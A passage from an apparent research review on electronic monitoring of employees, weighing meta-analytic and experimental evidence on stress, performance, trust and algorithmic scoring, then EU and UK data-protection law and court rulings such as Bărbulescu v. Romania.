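| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.04) | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.06) |
| Stress | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) | 0.16 (0.10 to 0.23) |
| Performance | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |

The link with stress appears only in the field studies. Siegel's team conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects of monitoring. This seems right, because participants in the laboratory had little reason to feel stressed. In one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes. None of them risked losing a bonus or a job over the results.

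However, the field studies are less able to show that monitoring causes stress. In nearly all the laboratory studies, the researchers chose whom to monitor, so monitoring was the only systematic difference between the groups. Nearly all the field studies instead compared existing groups or asked employees how much monitoring they experienced. Staff at a call centre that records every call may also face angry customers and tight schedules, which would make them more stressed than unmonitored workers elsewhere even if the recording had no effect. Monitoring probably causes some stress at work, but 0.16 could overstate the effect.

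Monitoring could modestly improve performance in real workplaces, but it could also slightly reduce it. The interval for the field samples ranges from small negative values to 0.11, which is as large as the average link with stress. Only eight of the 32 performance samples came from the field, although they contained most of the people.

### Targets, feedback and stated purpose

Employers often combine monitoring with a target, such as seven productive hours a day, or show workers their own figures. Siegel's team compared studies with and without these features. The number of samples is in brackets.

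| Monitoring | Job satisfaction | Stress | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a performance target | −0.25 (2) | 0.04 (2) | −0.01 (4) |
| Without a target | −0.08 (5) | −0.01 (12) | −0.02 (24) |
| With feedback | −0.31 (2) | 0.27 (4) | 0.05 (6) |
| Without feedback | −0.10 (5) | −0.02 (11) | −0.02 (21) |

Siegel's team take the first column as evidence that targets worsen the effect on satisfaction. This fits research on work pressure, but the −0.25 for monitoring with targets comes from two samples with 120 people in total. About half of its interval (−0.41 to −0.08) overlaps with the interval for monitoring without targets (−0.25 to 0.10). Targets made no visible difference to performance.

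Monitoring seems to do much more harm when it includes feedback, but the difference may come entirely from comparing students folding paper in a laboratory with employees doing their jobs. Every study of stress without feedback took place in a laboratory, while three of the four samples with feedback came from the field. For job satisfaction, all the studies without feedback were laboratory studies and all those with feedback were field studies.

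The reason an employer gives for monitoring might also matter. In the 2020 version by Ravid and colleagues, monitoring for appraisal or loss prevention was associated with more negative attitudes (*r* = −0.20), and monitoring for training and development with more positive ones (*r* = 0.20). The positive correlation comes from three samples, and its interval includes zero. Monitoring for administrative or safety purposes had a correlation of 0.20 with task performance, compared with 0.08 for monitoring meant to improve performance. These two intervals overlap, so the difference doesn't show that monitoring for administrative or safety purposes improves performance more.

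Monitoring without a stated purpose had a correlation of −0.07 with performance, which was not clearly different from zero. The 2020 paper also reports that stress rose significantly whatever the purpose, but its interval for administrative and safety monitoring runs from −0.04 to 0.37, which includes zero. Siegel's team found slightly lower satisfaction when participants received no explanation and slightly higher stress when they were told that the purpose was performance, but none of the differences was clear, and the team had too few studies to settle the question.

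### Why an average near zero can hide larger effects

Suppose monitoring leads half of an accounts team to process two more invoices a day and the other half to process two fewer. The team's average doesn't change, although monitoring has changed everyone's output.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in one person. Agency theory, which economists often use to describe employment, assumes that employees will do as little as they can get away with when the employer can't see them, so monitoring should raise effort. Stress researchers expect the extra pressure to wear people down, perhaps after a short burst of activity. The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1993 that people who feel mistrusted respond by working less hard. An analyst might cut short a coffee break because of the idle timer, as agency theory predicts, but also stop volunteering to check colleagues' figures, as Frey's argument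 predicts.

In the review *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, König (2024) offers this as a possible reason for the small averages. The review describes the overall effect on performance as neutral, with a small increase in strain and slightly worse attitudes towards the job. König also co-wrote the Siegel meta-analysis, so the agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

The meta-analyses contain some evidence that effects vary between workplaces. Siegel's team estimated that the true correlation between monitoring and performance has a standard deviation of 0.10 across studies. If those correlations follow a bell curve around the average of −0.01, about 14% of them are above 0.10 and about 18% are below −0.10. For stress, the average is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.18, which implies, on the same assumption, that monitored people are less stressed than unmonitored ones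 in about a quarter of cases. Ravid's team found the link with stress more consistent, because chance and measurement error could explain about three-quarters of the differences between the studies it analysed.

Vendors and unions can both cite this variation, since monitoring may work in some companies and do damage in others. But the comparisons of targets, feedback and purpose are too weak to predict which will happen where.

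Another explanation for the missing gains, König told Scientific American, is that people get used to monitoring, so workers might briefly improve and then go back to their normal routines. As evidence, the review cites police body cameras, which don't seem to change the behaviour of officers or the public much in the long term. If workers do get used to monitoring, an employer who tests the software for a month could see a gain that is gone by the end of the year.

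Habituation can't be the whole explanation, though. Laboratory experiments are short, so any early improvement should show up in them before it fades, but on average there was none. The participants may have had too little at stake to respond. Ravid's simpler explanation is that some employees find ways around the software, such as tapping the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch.

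### Experiments with remote workers

The field experiment closest to monitored desk work took place on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, tested whether the effects of monitoring depended on how managers justified it. Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success*, a news article from Lyons's university, describes the design. All 434 workers did the same kind of task and began with monitoring software running. Kala and Lyons divided them into stronger and weaker performers, then randomly assigned the workers in each category to one of three groups.

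All the weaker performers were told that they needed to improve. One group had to keep the software on and was told that this was because of their output. A second group also had to keep it on but was given no reason. A third group could turn it off.

All the stronger performers received praise. One group could turn the monitoring software off because of their good work, a second had to keep it on, and a third could turn it off but was not told why.

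Monitoring had no significant effect on performance on average, but failing to explain the decision about who could turn it off did. Weaker performers who had to keep the software on without being given a reason produced about 17% less than those who could turn it off. Stronger performers who could turn it off without being given a reason also produced about 17% less than those who had to keep it on. Scientific American, which rounds this drop to nearly 20%, adds that stronger performers' productivity didn't fall when they were told that they could turn the software off in recognition of their good work.

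The software itself probably didn't keep the stronger performers productive, although the magazine suggests that their drop in output shows some benefit from it. Output didn't fall in the group that received the same freedom with an explanation. Lyons concludes that clarity mattered, independently of the monitoring. The stronger performers didn't regard the freedom as much of a reward. They reported no gain in job satisfaction and said they wanted more pay.

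Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than most field studies, and the work is much closer to office work than a factory line is. But freelancers can switch clients more easily than employees can change jobs, and most employees' work varies more than a single repeated task. The six groups also averaged only about 72 people each. Everyone had worked under monitoring at the start, so the experiment tested the effects of continuing it or making it optional, not of introducing it.

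Another experiment with remote workers favours monitoring. In *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020) let workers in Kenya see more of what the people checking their work were doing, without changing the pay or the monitoring technology. The workers did better on parts of the task that didn't directly affect their pay. This suggests that remote workers may take more care when they know that someone reads what they send in. A program that silently records key presses doesn't show them this, but a manager could by replying to their work.

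### Evidence from call centres, factories and transport

Most of the other findings in favour of monitoring come from work that is easier to measure than a typical desk job. In one of the two field studies in Bhave's *The Invisible Eye* (2014), call-centre workers had better call quality when they were assessed electronically more often. These workers spend all day at a computer, but the assessments looked at their calls, so the finding supports regular review of a support team's calls more than it supports counting an analyst's app switches.

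*Money or Monitoring* (2025) describes an experiment with new workers at a Chinese car manufacturer, some of whom were given a larger signing bonus, monitored more closely, or both. Closer monitoring raised output and improved workers' ratings from their managers, but more of them quit. Larger bonuses also raised output, because people worked longer hours, and fewer of them quit. Office employers might face the same trade-off with monitoring, and if they looked only at output, they would miss the cost of replacing people who quit. The gain in output won't be the same size in an office, because output on a car line is much easier to check than the quality of a contract review.

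Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, collected data from 223 employees in China at two points in time and found that monitoring was associated with better performance, whether it was meant to develop staff or to prevent misconduct. They attribute part of the link to employees' greater confidence in their own ability. But the study did not assign employees to monitoring at random, so the link may exist because well-run companies monitor more and also have staff who perform better.

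Monitoring seems to work best on a single behaviour that can be measured accurately. In an experiment by Gosnell and colleagues, cited by Siegel's team, airline captains used less fuel when monitored, especially if they had a specific target to meet. Activity logs give only indirect evidence of good desk work, unlike fuel gauges, which measure fuel directly.

Even an accurate measure can cause problems in the parts of a job it doesn't cover. A 2020 study found that electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash, according to Scientific American. Drivers may have hurried to finish their routes within the limit. Desk workers don't face the same danger, but they could respond similarly. A support agent with a target for call length can meet it by ending calls before solving the customer's problem. Siegel's team cite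 a 2002 experiment by Stanton and Julian in which people concentrated on the monitored parts of their work and neglected the rest.

Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) reports an experiment at a mobile phone factory in China, where putting curtains around some production lines made it harder for managers to watch the workers. Those lines produced more, partly because workers could try out better methods without having to hide them. The curtains blocked people's view and gave privacy to a whole group, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an office switched off individual activity tracking. A similar effect could still occur in desk work, where an analyst who fears losing productive minutes may avoid spending a morning learning a faster tool.

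### Gaps in the evidence

Much of this research is about old technology. Half of the studies in the Siegel meta-analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and the oldest is from 1986. A clerk whose terminal counted keystrokes in 1986 was monitored very differently from someone working at home today whose employer records screenshots, web addresses and chat messages. Newer systems could be more stressful because they record more, or less stressful because people are used to software that collects data about them.

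Most of the studies took place in call centres or laboratories, and many participants were students or clerical workers. The laboratory studies often measured performance as speed or the number of corrected entries. The average effect on performance is therefore weak evidence of how monitoring affects lawyers or programmers, whose work is hard to count.

Researchers also lack a standard way to measure how much monitoring someone experiences. Many studies use their own questionnaires, and in some field studies the same person reports both the monitoring and the stress. People who are already unhappy at work may notice monitoring more, or describe it as more intense, which would make the link between monitoring and stress look stronger than it is. König's review calls for validated measures and for studies that follow people over time, from the decision to introduce monitoring until the monitoring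 ends.

Siegel's team found no research on which personnel policies accompany monitoring or how monitoring and performance pay interact. This is a serious gap because a score that only the worker sees may have quite different effects from one used to decide a bonus.

There is even less evidence on AI scoring. Siegel's team last updated their search in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Neither their comparisons nor those in Ravid's 2020 version separate AI-generated scores from simple counts, so the averages can't show whether workers find an AI label such as "Attention Needed" more stressful than a bar chart of hours, or whether either one leads to better work.

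## Effects on autonomy and trust, and what makes them better or worse

Studies of why monitoring might harm workers mostly propose four causes. The table applies them to an analyst whose employer installs software that counts idle minutes, and gives an experiment that could test each cause.

| Proposed cause | How it might affect the analyst | What an experiment could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Less control over how to work | Stops reading reports on paper because only screen time counts | Whether people may choose their own method |
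| Fear of evaluation | Worries about how a ten-minute pause will look | Whether anyone uses the records to judge people |
| Loss of privacy | Stops messaging a doctor from the work laptop | How much personal content the software records |
| Monitoring taken as a sign of distrust | Stops making an extra effort for a manager who seems to expect slacking | The reason managers give for the monitoring |

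In each experiment, the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Most of the evidence from real workplaces comes from surveys, which can show only an association.

### What surveys of workers show

For *Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move*, Glavin, Bierman and Schieman (2024) surveyed a national sample of 3,508 Canadian workers. They asked how much surveillance people perceived overall, so that workers in any job could answer. They then used a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once, to test whether surveillance was linked to distress and job satisfaction through three sources of stress: job pressure, reduced autonomy and privacy violations.

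The part of the association that runs through one of these, such as autonomy, is:

*indirect association = a × b*

Here *a* is the change in autonomy that goes with one more point of perceived surveillance, and *b* is the change in distress that goes with one more point of autonomy. If, for illustration, *a* were −0.2 and *b* were −0.3, one more point of perceived surveillance would go with 0.06 points more distress through reduced autonomy.

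Glavin and colleagues found that workers who perceived more surveillance reported more pressure, less autonomy and more privacy violations. Together, these three factors fully accounted for the link between surveillance and psychological distress. They were also linked to lower job satisfaction. But among workers with similar levels of all three, those who perceived more surveillance were more satisfied, which balanced out the negative effect.

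The model is consistent with monitoring causing distress by making work more pressured and less free. Like the field studies of stress, it can't prove this, because demanding employers may monitor more and distressed workers may notice monitoring more. LPE Project's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You* reports a similar association in the United States, where workers under more intensive productivity monitoring were more anxious and more likely to need to work at unsafe speeds, although unsafe speed is mainly a problem in physical jobs.

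*The threat of electronic performance monitoring* (Wolff, White and colleagues, 2024) examined how monitoring affects people's sense of privacy and their basic psychological needs. A summary from FAU, the German university where some of the researchers work (*Article on Electronic Performance Monitoring, Leader-Member Exchange (LMX), and Privacy Invasion published*), reports that monitored employees worried about their privacy and felt that their needs for autonomy, competence and rapport were threatened. These feelings were linked to lower motivation and a stronger intention to quit. Wanting to quit could partly cause these feelings, since someone who already wants to leave may find the software more threatening.

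Monitoring may also make people feel that nobody at work values them. Jansen, Noorda and colleagues (2025), in *Watched but Not Seen*, call this "misrecognition" and compare intense monitoring to imprisonment, because both restrict people's freedom to move about and organise their day. They analysed survey answers from 3,089 employees in the Netherlands between 2018 and 2020. The employees reported whether devices, supervisors, colleagues or clients monitored four aspects of their work: presence, activity or timekeeping, performance, and compliance with procedures. Devices included time clocks and cameras as well as computer software.

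For each additional aspect that devices monitored, employees scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale of misrecognition at work. Employees whose devices monitored all four aspects would therefore score about 0.19 points higher than those whose devices monitored none. This difference is far too small to support the comparison of ordinary office monitoring with imprisonment. Jansen and colleagues also report a large standardised effect of 0.42 on feeling excluded from society, but their other figures imply about 0.04, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

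Monitoring by supervisors had no clear link with misrecognition at work. Its estimate was 0.016 per aspect, compared with 0.047 for electronic monitoring, and chance could explain the difference. Jansen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that electronic monitoring has the stronger association.

### When managers can see the data

Scenario studies can vary one feature at a time, which surveys can't. Wolff, Niessen and colleagues (2025), in *Who’s watching you?*, presented 886 people with a description of software that monitors their work. The researchers varied five features of the scenario:

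- whether only the employee or also the manager had access to the data
- whether the software reduced the employee's workload a little or a lot
- whether the employee had a good or poor relationship with the manager
- whether the manager focused on tasks or on relationships
- whether a works council, an elected body that represents staff, offered support

When managers could see the data, people expected more anxiety about evaluation, felt a greater invasion of privacy, saw a greater threat to their needs and accepted the software less. Social features of the scenario, such as a good relationship with the manager or support from a works council, did not reduce these reactions, even when the software was useful.

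This is good evidence that access affects people's first reactions, because the researchers controlled who had access in each scenario. It can't separate fear of evaluation from loss of privacy, because giving managers access increased both. People were also reacting to a description of the software, and someone who has used it for a year may have stopped thinking about it or had a bad appraisal because of it.

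### Monitoring by algorithms and by people

Replacing a supervisor's checks with AI scoring may reduce employees' sense of autonomy. In most of their experiments, Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people felt less autonomous when monitored by an algorithm than by a person. They argue that people expect an algorithm to misinterpret behaviour out of context, so they feel they have to act in ways it will interpret correctly. People tend to assume that a human observer will understand what they meant.

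In the first experiment, 107 people each recalled one time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one time when a person had. They remembered having less autonomy under AI (2.81 versus 3.32 on a seven-point scale) and a stronger wish to resist (3.54 versus 2.93). The situations they chose may have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of AI itself.

The next two experiments took place on Zoom, mostly with university students. Participants first thought of themes for a theme park in groups while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was really a Zoom account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Participants then invented attractions for the park alone.

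| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment (157 people): ideas per person | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| Second experiment: share who criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| Third experiment (117 people): ideas per person | 6.18 | 7.74 |
| Third experiment: share who criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |

In the second experiment, the human assistant left the online room and came back to deliver the message in person, while the AI feed stayed throughout and sent the message as text. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in the third experiment. Participants monitored by AI still produced about 20% fewer ideas than those monitored by a human, and they rated their autonomy lower, at 3.91 compared with 4.61.

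However, in the researchers' statistical model, reduced autonomy helped to explain the criticism but had almost no relationship with the number of ideas. People may instead have come up with fewer ideas because they put less effort into impressing a machine or found its message more distracting. Both groups were monitored, so the experiments can't show whether either kind of monitoring was worse than none.

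In real monitoring software, AI often produces a score and a manager acts on it. The experiments don't show how people would respond to that arrangement, but they do give employers a reason not to assume that staff will trust an automated judgement just because it seems impartial.

### Why monitored people may break more rules

Meta-analysis links monitoring to slightly more counterproductive behaviour. Chase Thiel, a business professor at the University of Wyoming, and colleagues tested whether monitoring could cause this behaviour.

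Jean (2022) reports in *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* that Thiel's team first surveyed 100 US employees. Those who were monitored by their employers reported taking more unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions more, deliberately working more slowly, and damaging or stealing more of their employer's property. The team then gave 200 employees a series of tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and the half who were told they would be monitored electronically cheated more.

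In BRINK News' *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, Thiel says that workers under frequent monitoring "no longer feel like they have control over their choices", and so feel less morally responsible for what they do. For example, an analyst who would normally correct a small error in an expenses claim might leave it for the system to catch. Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues (2025), in *It's not my responsibility*, also link algorithms that restrict autonomy to unethical behaviour and a tendency to shift responsibility elsewhere.

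The experiment is better evidence of causation than the survey. But people risk much less by cheating on a task for researchers than by stealing from an employer who could dismiss them, and with about 100 people in each group, any estimate of the size of the effect will be imprecise. An employer could also catch more of the misconduct that appears in logs while other staff become less careful about rules the software doesn't check.

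Another explanation, from *Trouble with big brother* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2023), is that monitoring has counterproductive effects because it damages the relationship between staff and their manager. Thiel told Jean that workers think something like "They don't trust me, they don't value me", and ask why they should do good work. If the problem is lost control, workers need more choice in how they do the job, but if it is distrust, a manager's behaviour and stated reasons may matter more.

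### Does telling workers help?

Thiel recommends that employers tell staff exactly what they will and won't monitor, and who will see the data. Many employers seem to disclose much less. In a Canadian survey summarised by ESCP, a European business school, over 80% of employees reported at least one form of electronic surveillance, but only 4% considered their employer fully transparent.

Telling people about monitoring lets them protect themselves, for instance by keeping private messages off a work laptop. There is less evidence that it improves how they feel about being monitored. In the 2025 scenario study by Wolff and colleagues, people who believed strongly in data transparency at work reacted less badly when managers had access. But that belief was part of their own outlook, and an employer can't create it by sending a privacy notice.

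In Thiel's cheating experiment, people who expected monitoring behaved worse than people who had no reason to expect it. That comparison doesn't show whether telling monitored employees about the monitoring improves or worsens their behavior. To test this, an employer or researcher would have to monitor everyone, tell half at the start and the rest later, and count the second group's reaction on finding out as part of the result.

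Explaining the reason for monitoring may help more than only telling workers about it. In Kala and Lyons's experiment with freelancers, output suffered when managers didn't explain their decisions about the software. But common justifications did not make heavy monitoring seem more ethical in 2017 work by Holt and colleagues, cited in Ethical Systems' research summary *Workplace Surveillance*. A manager who explains why the team needs to log hours for client billing may persuade people, but that explanation would not justify recording every key they press.

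### Giving workers a say

In two laboratory studies, one by Alge and one by Douthitt and Aiello, monitoring had weaker negative effects when people took part in decisions about it or had control over it. Siegel, König and Jörg (2025), who cite both studies in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, doubt that the results transfer well to real jobs, because managers several levels above the affected employees often make the decisions, and new employees usually find the system already in place.

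The researchers therefore looked for forms of participation that already exist at work. They collected questionnaires from 391 blue-collar workers (365 according to the paper's abstract) at 29 German industrial organisations. The workers ticked which of 15 monitoring techniques their company used, such as recording how fast they worked. They also rated how far their supervisor involved them in decisions and how much influence their works council had.

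Stress was higher in organisations where workers reported more monitoring techniques, by 0.10 points on a five-point scale for each extra technique (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). Neither a supervisor who invited ideas nor an influential works council reliably weakened this link. Workers whose supervisors were more open to their ideas were more satisfied overall, but this benefit did not depend on how much monitoring they faced.

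Siegel and colleagues also report that, contrary to their expectations, greater works council influence was associated with more monitoring. Their estimate is 1.05, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.33. This appears to be a ratio of the number of monitoring techniques, in which case 1 means no difference and there is no clear relationship, because the interval includes 1. Organisations with a works council used almost the same number of techniques on average (5.8) as those without one (5.6).

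These findings leave open whether giving workers a say in the design of monitoring helps, because a supervisor can welcome suggestions about the work without letting anyone change the monitoring software. A direct test would let some teams choose settings, such as the idle threshold and which applications count as productive, and compare them with teams given the same settings without a choice. Workers know which settings misrepresent their jobs, so their advice could make the scores more accurate even if it didn't reduce stress.

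### Using the data to help people improve

Of the remedies, developmental use has the best experimental evidence. It means giving workers feedback to help them improve instead of grading them. In their fourth experiment, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in telephone sales, where either an algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls. Half read that the analysis would be used to evaluate their performance, and half that it would be used to give them developmental feedback. The experiment used two measures, both on seven-point scales.

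| Purpose and monitor | Perceived autonomy | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by an algorithm | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Evaluation by a person | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Development, with an algorithm | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Development, with a person | 3.03 | 4.55 |

When the purpose of monitoring was to help employees develop, they felt more autonomy and less intention to quit, whether a person or an algorithm monitored them. The effect was larger for the algorithm, and people no longer felt clearly less free under it than under a person. One reason may be that no human sees their mistakes when an algorithm does the monitoring. That also fits Wolff and colleagues' finding that people object to managers having access.

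The participants only imagined the job, so they had no experience of the employer to make them doubt its stated purpose. Siegel and colleagues asked real workers what they thought the data was for. Within organisations, monitoring had a slightly more positive link with engagement among workers who saw its purpose as more developmental. Between organisations, however, monitoring had a more negative link with engagement and satisfaction where workers on average saw its purpose as more developmental. The study covered only 29 organisations, so a few unusual workplaces could have produced this second result.

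Workers who thought their employer used the data to control them were more stressed. Within organisations, stress had a correlation of 0.40 with this belief and 0.13 with the number of monitoring techniques. The purpose of monitoring may matter more than the amount. But one of the questions about control asked whether data collection increased performance and time pressure, so the measure partly overlaps with stress and probably exaggerates the difference.

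In two studies of managers and their staff, Thiel, McClean and colleagues (*Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust*, 2024) found that performance fell and deviant behaviour rose when supervisors used monitoring for control. An employer who wants the benefits of using monitoring to develop staff therefore has to keep the data out of appraisals, pay and discipline in practice. Staff who see a colleague disciplined over a "coaching" score are unlikely to believe again that the monitoring is for coaching.

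### Team figures and a right to pause

Reporting only team totals would give employees much less reason to fear individual evaluation. In the scenario study by Wolff and colleagues, people preferred software whose data their manager couldn't see. This supports the point only indirectly, because the study varied whether managers could access individual data and didn't test team data. Employees may still feel pressure from colleagues when their slow week lowers the team's total.

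Team totals also have drawbacks, because a manager can't use them to coach one person and an overworked employee can't use them to prove long hours. An employer could avoid both problems by letting workers see their own records and choose whether to share them, while managers receive only the team's figures.

A right to pause monitoring addresses control and privacy more directly. The laboratory finding that control over monitoring reduces harm supports giving workers this right. Kala and Lyons's results suggest that an employer could probably offer it without losing much output, but that workers probably wouldn't be grateful for it.

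In an office, workers who can pause monitoring could protect only the private activity they expect, as with Meta's 30-minute pauses. They may also avoid pausing if their manager can see how often they do it, or if paused time lowers their productivity score.

### Fair treatment and good managers

Some evidence suggests that how an employer treats people in general affects how they respond to monitoring. Thiel told BRINK News that employees who felt fairly treated were less likely to lose their sense of control and misbehave when monitoring began. According to FAU's summary of the 2024 study by Wolff and colleagues, a good relationship with the manager can also reduce some of the harm.

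The 2025 scenario study found no such protection from a good relationship. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because reading a few lines about a supportive manager may not have the same effect as working with one for years. Even if good relationships do protect people, employers can't rely on them indefinitely, because Thiel's 2023 study suggests that monitoring gradually weakens them.

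### Benefits that workers report

Some workers find activity records useful. Johnathan Williams, a truck stop manager in Wyoming who is monitored and monitors others, told Jean that recordings can prove someone was at work when the time clock failed to register them. Siegel and colleagues say employees can also claim overtime more easily if a system has recorded it. For a desk worker, a log of activity at 22:00 could support a complaint about workload, if the worker can get a copy.

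Williams also said that some staff, including some of the best, disliked constant recording and felt it put them under pressure. So the same system can protect workers in a dispute but also lower morale.

Monitoring might also make appraisals fairer, for instance by showing a manager that someone who works from home does as much as colleagues in the office. Thiel acknowledges that some employees see it this way, although the team did not study such reactions. The positive direct link with job satisfaction in the Canadian survey could reflect such benefits, but Glavin and colleagues' model doesn't identify the reason. Any gain in fairness also depends on the accuracy of the records, because a score that favours people who type a lot may replace a manager's bias against remote staff.

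### Who is monitored most

The European survey figures show which sectors use activity monitoring most, but not which people within an office are watched most closely. ADP's survey found little difference in this respect between remote and on-site workers.

University of Waterloo's *The watchful eye of digital surveillance at work* argues that workers from racialised communities tend to face closer scrutiny. This is plausible, because managers choose whose records to examine even when the software covers everyone. To measure this in an office, researchers would need to compare how often managers opened and acted on the records of people doing the same job for the same employer. Employers could do this themselves if their monitoring software logs which records managers open.

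## Legal limits in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European law has no general ban on activity monitoring, but employers have to justify each system under data protection law, chiefly the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, including logs filed under a staff number rather than a name. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and the two are still similar.

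### How the data protection test works

An employer first has to state a specific purpose for collecting data. Article 5 of the GDPR restricts later use for incompatible purposes, so a company that collects log-in records to detect intruders can't simply start using them in appraisals.

The employer then needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. Consent rarely works in employment because it has to be freely given, and an employee who worries about what refusing would do to their job isn't free to refuse. The Article 29 Working Party's *Avis sur le traitement des données à caractère personnel*, an opinion that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in June 2017, takes the view that, for this reason, employees can seldom give valid consent. Consent may be valid for something truly optional, such as a focus report that only the worker can see.

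A legal obligation can justify recording working hours. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that member states must require employers to have a system that measures daily working time. Employers can meet this requirement by recording start times, finish times and breaks, so it doesn't justify counting keystrokes.

Most private employers therefore rely on their "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for monitoring. The interest must be lawful and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and the workers' rights must not outweigh it.

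Necessity means that the employer couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose by a less intrusive method. A company that wants to cancel unused software needs to know whether anyone opened a program, but not who did. Necessity also depends on whether the data measures what the employer wants to know. If idle time is a poor measure of how long an analyst worked, the employer will struggle to argue that it needs to record idle time to measure working hours.

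A necessary system can still fail the proportionality test, which weighs the employer's interest against the intrusion. The intrusion is worse if the employer records continuously, captures content, monitors people in their homes, keeps data for a long time or uses the records to cut pay.

Articles 13 and 14 require the employer to tell workers what it collects, why, on what legal basis, who receives it and how long it will keep it. An employer can't do this properly if its vendor passes staff details to undisclosed companies. A system that fails the earlier steps is still unlawful, even if the employer gives workers a clear notice.

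Article 35 requires employers to carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any monitoring that is likely to create a high risk for workers. In it, the employer describes the system, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and how it will reduce them. The employer should also seek the views of workers or their representatives where appropriate. According to RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*, Ireland's regulator will ask to see the assessment if someone complains.

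Under Article 15 of the GDPR, workers can ask for a copy of their data, including any score calculated from it. The employer normally has a month to reply. An overworked employee could use this right to obtain the log of their late-night activity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, which Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks up in the regulation's text. One change would let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Employers might try to use this change to refuse workers who request their records during a dismissal dispute.

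Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as dismissal. These decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When the basis is contract or consent, the worker must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. An employer can't avoid the rule just by having a manager approve every result. In a 2023 case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's productivity score that an employer routinely follows.

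### Team totals, idle time and screenshots

Suppose an employer wants to know how its remote finance team is coping and whether people are working their hours. The table applies the test to three ways of finding out. The assessments are general because the result in a real case depends on its facts.

| Step | Team totals | Individual idle time | Constant screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Good for judging workload | Weak for measuring working hours | Very weak for routine supervision |
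| Proportionality | Usually acceptable if the group is large enough | Doubtful, and worse if it affects pay | Almost always fails |
| Impact assessment | Advisable, and required if collection carries a high risk | Required in most cases | Required |
| Access request | Any individual records behind the totals | The log and any score based on it | The worker's images, with other people's details protected |
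| Automated decisions | Unlikely | Possible if a threshold triggers a pay cut | Possible if AI labels the images and triggers a warning |

Team totals are the easiest to justify, but the software usually has to record each person's activity to calculate them. The GDPR applies to those individual records as well, and the employer should delete them as soon as it no longer needs them.

Staff could enter their own start and finish times, and a manager could ask about discrepancies, so an idle timer is hard to defend as necessary for recording working hours. Screenshots are easier to defend in a short, targeted investigation, such as when there is evidence that an employee is copying client files, than as a daily check on everyone.

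### Private messages and the Bărbulescu ruling

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects workers' privacy. The Convention is separate from EU law and binds the UK too. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights set out how national courts should assess the monitoring of employees' communications.

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week. It then showed him a 45-page transcript, which included messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. The company dismissed him for using office equipment for personal purposes, which he knew it had banned.

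A smaller panel of the Court found no violation in 2016, but the Grand Chamber disagreed by 11 votes to 6. The Romanian courts had not established whether the company told Bărbulescu in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether it could have used less intrusive methods. The Grand Chamber held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It told national courts to consider:

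- whether the employer notified the worker clearly and in advance
- how extensive the monitoring was, including whether it covered content or only the flow of messages, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, with stronger ones needed for reading content
- whether a less intrusive method was available
- what happened to the worker as a result, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim
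- whether there were adequate safeguards, especially against reading content without prior notice

These factors overlap heavily with the GDPR test. They are also why a company that counts the messages an analyst sends has less to justify than one that runs the same messages through a language model.

In March 2024 France's highest civil court ruled that an employer couldn't dismiss a woman over messages she had sent to a private group from her work email, according to the *Tables Informatique & Libertés* (2025), a digest of decisions from the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. The opinions in the messages had not affected her job or her dealings with colleagues and the public.

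### Germany's keylogger ruling

In July 2017, a few weeks before the *Bărbulescu* judgment, Germany's Federal Labour Court decided a case about a web developer. His employer had emailed staff to say it would log all internet traffic and use of its systems. It then installed software on his computer that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The company dismissed him after he admitted doing some private work on the computer, including programming a game, though he said it was limited and mostly done during breaks.

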